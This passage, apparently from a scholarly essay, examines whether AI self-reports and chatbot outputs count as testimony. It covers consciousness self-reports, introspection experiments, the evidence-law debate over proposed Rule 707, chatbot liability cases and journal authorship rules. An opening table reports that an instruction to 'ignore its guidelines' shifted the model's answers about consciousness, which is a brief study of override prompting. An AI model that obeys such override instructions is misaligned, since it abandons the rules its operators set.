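| Request | Affirmed | Denied | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are you conscious? | 2 | 23 | 0 |
| The same question, with one word and no hedging | 9 | 15 | 1 |
| An instruction to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly | 19 | 6 | 0 |
| A researcher's claim that it has experiences | 0 | 22 | 3 |

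When Šekrst asked a language model to write diary entries as itself, 24 of the 25 described a human day, with walks by the river and birdsong.

Šekrst proposes two conditions that a self-report must meet to be evidence for what it reports. The reference condition is that "I" must pick out the system that produces the report. Pythia failed this condition, since only 62 of 42,500 continuations from its smaller version contained a first-person description of an AI, and all 62 were accidental. The causation condition is that the reported state must help produce the report. A recording of someone saying "It's raining" fails this condition because it would play the same words in sunshine. Šekrst found no evidence that the assistant's reports met it. The objection applies to denials as well as affirmations, so a company that quotes its model's denial as reassurance has no better evidence than a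 user who quotes its claim to be afraid.

The largest model in the study had 1.4 billion weights, so the results may not carry over to leading systems. Šekrst claims only that nobody has shown the causation condition to be true of these models, not that it is false. People also learn from others how to talk about their feelings, but there is independent evidence that human reports vary with the states they describe. For instance, reports of pain change with the strength of the stimulus.

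*The Inconsistency Critique* agrees that denials deserve no special trust, citing people with depersonalization disorder, who sincerely report feeling like automatons though they plainly still have experiences. But it objects to dismissing self-reports as products of training, because models also learn history from human text and nobody dismisses their output about the Battle of Hastings for that reason. It recommends giving affirmations and denials equal initial weight, comparing both with behaviour and internal evidence, and stating in advance what would change one's mind.

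Šekrst's causation condition provides the distinction needed to answer this objection. Historians wrote that the battle took place in 1066 because it did, and models learned the date from what historians wrote. A model's inner states have no similar influence on the example conversations in which an assistant denies having any, because people chose those conversations without access to such states. The denial also fails as testimony on Lackey's account, because the assistant would probably have produced it whether or not it was true. The recommendation to say what would count as evidence is still good, and Šekrst follows it. A self-report would count if it stayed the same when the question was framed differently, if "I" referred to the system throughout, and if researchers could change the report by altering an internal state they had identified by other means.

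Jack Lindsey reported a partial success of this kind in 2025. Lindsey planted the internal representation of a known concept in Anthropic's Claude Opus models and tested whether they reported it. Under favourable conditions they did so about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms. Suppose there were 100 trials with a planted concept and 100 without, and a single false alarm. Then 20 of the 21 reports of a planted concept would be correct (95%), compared with 99 of the 179 denials (55%). A hearer should therefore trust the affirmations much more than the denials, whatever weight she gave them at first. She can work this out because the experimenter knows which trials had a planted concept, whereas nobody has a comparable record of whether a model is conscious.

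## Who answers for a machine's statement in law and publishing

Philosophers can leave open whether a chatbot's sentence counts as anyone's assertion, but a judge needs an answer before the case ends to decide whether a jury may hear the sentence or who should pay for the harm it caused. An editor also needs an answer when a model partly wrote a submission. Courts and publishers have mostly used categories they already had, such as the witness, the expert, the company website and the author. Their choices often resemble one of the philosophical views, but they made them to solve practical problems.

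### Hearsay without a person

In American courts, a witness generally may not repeat what someone said outside court to prove that it is true. If a driver testifies that a passer-by told her the traffic light was broken, the jury has to rely on the passer-by, whom nobody can question about what he saw. Lawyers call such evidence hearsay, and its legal definition covers only statements by persons.

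In written testimony to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules for its *Hearing on Proposed Amendments to Rule 609 and new Rule 707* (2026), Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, described how the federal rules of evidence treat a computer's conclusions. Such a conclusion is not hearsay, because no human uttered it. If no expert presents it, the rule on expert witnesses does not apply either, and the party offering it has to show little more than that it is relevant and authentic. The party can show authenticity with evidence that the system "produces an accurate result". The drafters wrote that phrase in 1968 with IBM counting machines and computerised business records in mind. Since 2017, the party has been able to provide this evidence in a written certificate instead of through a live witness.

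The law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule of evidence would clearly forbid a police officer from telling a jury that ChatGPT had identified the defendant as the culprit. The example comes from the abstract of his forthcoming article, which is reproduced in Solum (2026), *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*.

The committee has a different reason for thinking that the hearsay rule does not apply. According to Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, the law's remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and "an AI process cannot be cross-examined". In one sense it can, since anyone can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer, but a witness under cross-examination has sworn an oath, can go to prison for lying and may remember how she came to believe what she said. A chatbot faces no penalty for a false answer, and its explanation comes from the same kind of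 process as its first answer. The committee's remark therefore combines TsviBT's demand for a mind to question with Butlin and Viebahn's requirement that others be able to sanction a speaker.

The hearsay rule keeps out statements that the other side cannot test by questioning the speaker. A machine cannot be questioned, which seems to be a reason to extend the rule to its statements rather than exempt them. Bellin proposes doing this by widening the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI. Some could still be admitted under the rule's many exceptions, and Bellin thinks the framework is well suited to sorting good AI evidence from bad.

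Some of the exceptions would transfer easily. Courts admit many public records, for instance, because officials have a duty to keep them accurately, and a chatbot that copied an approval year from a regulator's page is repeating such a record. The exception for what people blurt out in shock would be harder to transfer. Courts admit these statements partly because a shocked person has little time to make things up, but a chatbot can make up a year as quickly as it can recall one. Bellin's proposal resembles Bell's method of reasoning about a chatbot as if it were a human testifier, and it shares the weakness that someone still has to notice where the comparison fails.

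In "Machine Testimony" (2017), Roth had already argued for safeguards designed for machines. She held that some machine evidence depends on the credibility of its source, much as human testimony does. A machine may be built to mislead, express its result badly or analyse the data wrongly, and a jury cannot see any of this from the output. She therefore recommended giving the other side access to the machine before trial and ways to challenge it in court. Her position is closest to the view that machines are a new kind of source, but her category came with guidance on deciding what to believe, which most of the labels philosophers have proposed lack.

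### The machine as an expert witness

In 2025 the committee instead proposed a new rule, Rule 707, that would treat some machine output like the opinion of a human expert. The rule would apply when a party offered "machine-generated evidence" without an expert and the same conclusion would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The party would then have to meet Rule 702's standards for experts, which require that the evidence help the jury or judge, be based on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case.

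An expert who relies on software has to show that the software is reliable, and the committee wanted to stop parties from avoiding this requirement by leaving the expert out. Roth told the committee about *United States v. Daniels* (2023), in which the government wanted an ordinary witness to present data that a program called Cellebrite had extracted from a phone. An FBI examiner stated that the job took about five minutes to learn and that "the software does all the work". The court excluded the testimony, but Roth thought another judge might have ruled differently. In 2025 a federal appeals court did allow an ordinary witness to describe using an Apple AirTag to trace undelivered mail to a postman's house. She had first tested the device herself, and Bertrand had no such evidence about his app.

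The 2025 text exempted "simple scientific instruments". The committee's explanatory note also called them "basic", and its examples included a mercury thermometer, an electronic scale and a battery-operated digital thermometer. The exemption was meant to separate instruments from machines that do an expert's work, but Roth objected that simplicity was the wrong test. Few people understand how a digital thermometer works, while a complex program for analysing DNA might pass as simple because it uses familiar statistics. She proposed deleting the exemption and relying on judicial notice, by which a court accepts a fact that is not open to reasonable dispute. That seems right, since people trust thermometers because of their track record rather than their simplicity.

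Roth also advised against calling a machine's output an "opinion", preferring "computer-generated conclusion". She feared that a lawyer would escape the rule by arguing that only humans can have opinions, just as only humans can make the assertions that count as hearsay. With her wording, the rule could apply to a chatbot before anyone settled what a chatbot's output is.

Rule 707 would still not have covered many ordinary outputs. Suppose a patent case depends on when regulators approved a medicine. A witness who says they approved it in 1998 is reporting a fact, not giving an expert opinion, so the rule would probably not apply to a chatbot's statement of the year, even if the chatbot had guessed. Bellin's proposal would cover the guess, because it does not depend on whether the output resembles an expert's work.

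### The comments and the new draft

The committee held two hearings on the rule and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). Some critics thought the rule unnecessary. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports the Justice Department's view that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the new rule addressed a speculative problem. One witness in the U.S. Courts' *Jan 15 Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) searched the case law up to January 2026 and found no case in which anyone tried to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert.

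Others thought the problem was real but the wording too broad. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, warned that lawyers would start disputing the time stamps on text messages. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), by contrast, said that police officers already present the results of tools they do not understand, such as facial recognition, and that a rule allowing machine evidence without an expert might encourage them. It wanted the rule to always require an expert, partly because a generally accurate device may be badly calibrated or out of date on a particular day.

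The lawyer Kaitlyn Stone made the related point that even if a system is usually right, nobody in court can explain how it applied its method to the case, including which data it gave most weight to or which alternatives it rejected. Her colleague William Carlucci doubted that the standards for experts would fit language models at all, since an expert has a particular field and a language model is a tool of general knowledge. Sosa's condition on instruments raises the same difficulty, because a court cannot easily judge whether a source is reliable in its field if the source has no defined field.

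In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule to cover only "artificial intelligence" rather than everything machine-generated. The new version replaces the exemption for simple instruments with judicial notice and requires a party to warn the other side in advance. It ordinarily requires an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but a court may accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. Furman's examples of such proof are convincing validation tests and objective studies with a low error rate.

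The draft note that accompanies the rule would have judges ask, among other things:

- whether the training data represent the population in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances;
- whether its output can be reproduced or audited;
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it and can get access to it.

These questions would help Ann, who could not tell which medicines a chatbot was reliable about. The chatbot's overall accuracy of 84.5% would not answer the second question if the medicine in her case was obscure.

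According to the note, a court should usually exclude output from systems whose workings nobody can explain, but a party can overcome the problem by having an expert describe the training and present studies that show a low error rate. This answer is reliabilist because it requires somebody to show that the machine's process mostly yields truths, but does not require the machine to have reasons or understand anything. Krzanowski and Lipińska would say that such output lacks justification, but a jury could hear it under this draft.

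If the output is admitted, the jury must still decide how much to believe it. The note suggests that the other side could point to the system's inconsistent answers, as it could with an absent human speaker's statements, and that the judge could warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. Roth agreed with such a warning but told the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules that it could not replace an examination of the system. Telling jurors that a machine may be wrong gives them no more information than users get from the same warning under a chatbot's answers.

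The committee decided not to publish the redraft for comment until technology experts had examined it. It planned to hear from them at its autumn meeting, scheduled for 15 October 2026 in Boston, according to PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. LCJ, a group of corporate and defence lawyers, wanted the experts to consider more than whether AI evidence should be admitted. Its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* asked whether anyone can properly test such evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. A rule looks unlikely. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules,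 so for now Bellin's police officer faces no clear obstacle.

### Companies that deploy chatbots

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for false information its chatbot gave a customer. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death, and it answered that a passenger could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. But the airline did not give the reduction after travel, as stated on another page of its website. Air Canada refused to pay and argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

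The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which requires the defendant to have made a false or misleading statement. It therefore attributed a statement to the airline as well as making it pay. This fits the idea of proxy assertion well. It also supports the broader version, on which a company can assert something through its chatbot that contradicts its own policy, as this answer did.

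The tribunal compared the chatbot to an ordinary web page, treating it as a means by which Air Canada gave information, so it did not need to decide whether the chatbot itself asserted anything. On that reasoning, Air Canada is the speaker however complex the chatbot is. The comparison would be harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, since its developer has no policy on most of the questions it answers.

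In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia and lost. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit unrelated to Walters, and the summary falsely described the complaint as accusing Walters of embezzlement. The court found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact, because the journalist had received warnings about ChatGPT's limits and soon established that the output was untrue. It also found that OpenAI had not been at fault in the way defamation law requires and that Walters had no damages to recover.

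The first of these grounds depends on the reader, as Lackey's idea of hearer testimony does. It leaves open the possibility that some readers can reasonably take ChatGPT's outputs as factual. Ruling that out would be hard to reconcile with how people use ChatGPT and how companies sell it. Air Canada's customer had no comparable warning and had good reason to expect the airline's website to describe its fares correctly. So the two decisions are compatible, even though only one company had to answer for its chatbot.

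Later rulings have taken different approaches. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was constitutionally protected speech. The judge allowed claims that the app was a defective product to go ahead, which at this stage treated the chatbot more like a product than a speaker. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg barred xAI from spreading a false claim that its chatbot Grok had posted about the funding of the campaign group Campact. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement because it had appeared on Grok's public account. The German decision against the clinic whose chatbot invented titles for its doctors also held the company responsible.

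### Why the law does not settle what an output is

The same sentence can fall into several of these categories at once. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot gives a customer the wrong dose. No person has made a statement under the American hearsay rule, but the pharmacy has made one under the reasoning in *Moffatt*. A product liability lawyer might also argue that the pharmacy supplied a defective device. A philosopher who tried to infer from the law what the output is would have to conclude that nobody said it, that the pharmacy said it and that it was a malfunction. Lawyers can accept all three classifications because they use each to decide a different question: what a jury may hear, who made a promise or gave information, and who should pay for an injury.

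Lawmakers can also change a classification at will. If Congress adopted Bellin's definition, ChatGPT's outputs would become hearsay without any change in ChatGPT. The law has long treated corporations as persons for many purposes, and hardly anyone concludes that a corporation has a mind.

A ruling on evidence doesn't settle whether anyone can learn from a model's output. People learn things from hearsay every day, and a court that excludes a neighbour's remark isn't denying that the hearer gained knowledge from it. Courts exclude evidence for reasons such as fairness to the other side and the risk that a jury will give it too much weight. Someone reading an output at home, who can open the regulator's page, has different needs.

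On one philosophical view, assertion is a status that a community confers by holding speakers to certain norms. Courts are part of that community, so their decisions bear on whether chatbots assert things. But the courts that attributed a chatbot's words to anyone attributed them to the company, and the company paid. No court fined a chatbot, which seems to have nothing a fine could take. On this view, then, the decisions are evidence that companies assert things through chatbots, but not that chatbots themselves do.

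### Authors, editors and marked text

Academic journals had to decide early in 2023 whether a language model could be an author, after several papers listed ChatGPT as one. *Nature* announced that it would not accept a model as an author, because authors are accountable for their work and a model cannot be. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journal editors, took the same position and added that a model cannot declare a conflict of interest or sign a copyright agreement. Researchers may still use models if they disclose it, and they are responsible for every sentence, including those a model wrote.

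This policy nearly makes the sanction condition a rule of publishing. The exception is that journals list researchers who died before publication, though they can no longer correct or defend the work. But these researchers could have answered for the work when they did it, and the surviving authors can answer for it now. If a paper gives the wrong approval year because a model guessed it, the authors have told their readers something false, just as Ruyant's doctor would by pasting a chatbot's sentence into a letter.

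A journal's policy ensures that somebody answers for each sentence. The forum LessWrong went further in March 2026, when it began requiring authors to mark off a model's output from their own text, so that readers also know where each sentence came from. The case for this rule resembles TsviBT's argument on the same forum that readers will misjudge a writer if they mistake a model's sentences for the writer's own.

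Some authors object that the text is theirs because they edit what a model drafts, check it and vouch for all of it. They have a strong case for a sentence such as "The medicine won approval in 1998". An author who has looked up the year and is willing to defend it has given her word, and it makes little difference who first typed the sentence. A speaker who reads out a speechwriter's draft is in the same position.

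The objection is weaker for an argument or a personal account. Readers of a long argument reasonably assume that its author tried alternatives and saw why they failed, but an author can approve a model's argument without having done so. Still, an author can mark a model's paragraph and also vouch for it by writing underneath that she has checked every claim. The real drawback for her is that some readers will skip the marked paragraph, which is unfair if she checked it but understandable if they can't tell whether she did.

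### Requiring grounds before a verdict

Journals and companies can answer for an error after it happens, but that does little to help someone who has already acted on it. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (Jülich, 2026) proposes a certificate of grounds that would apply before a machine states a high-stakes verdict as settled.

The redraft of Rule 707 has a similar purpose, but in exceptional circumstances it would let a court accept independent test results in place of an explanation, which the certificate would not allow. Suppose a chatbot recalls the approval year, cannot cite a source, and has been right about 99% of well-documented medicines in such tests. Those results could be enough for a court, but under Jülich's standard the answer would remain "Undetermined", because an error rate describes the system and gives the reader nothing to check about this particular year. The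 court's approach suits an instrument with a known range, while Jülich's is better for a decision that someone will want to contest, such as a refusal of benefits, where it is not enough to know that the system is usually right about other people.

The two also depend on different people to find errors. In court, an opponent with a lawyer has a strong motive to find the flaw in the evidence. Most people who read a certificate on a screen have no lawyer, little time and perhaps no idea that the linked page gives a different year. Certificates protect these readers only if someone independent checks many of them and the organisation that deploys the machine answers for the false ones.
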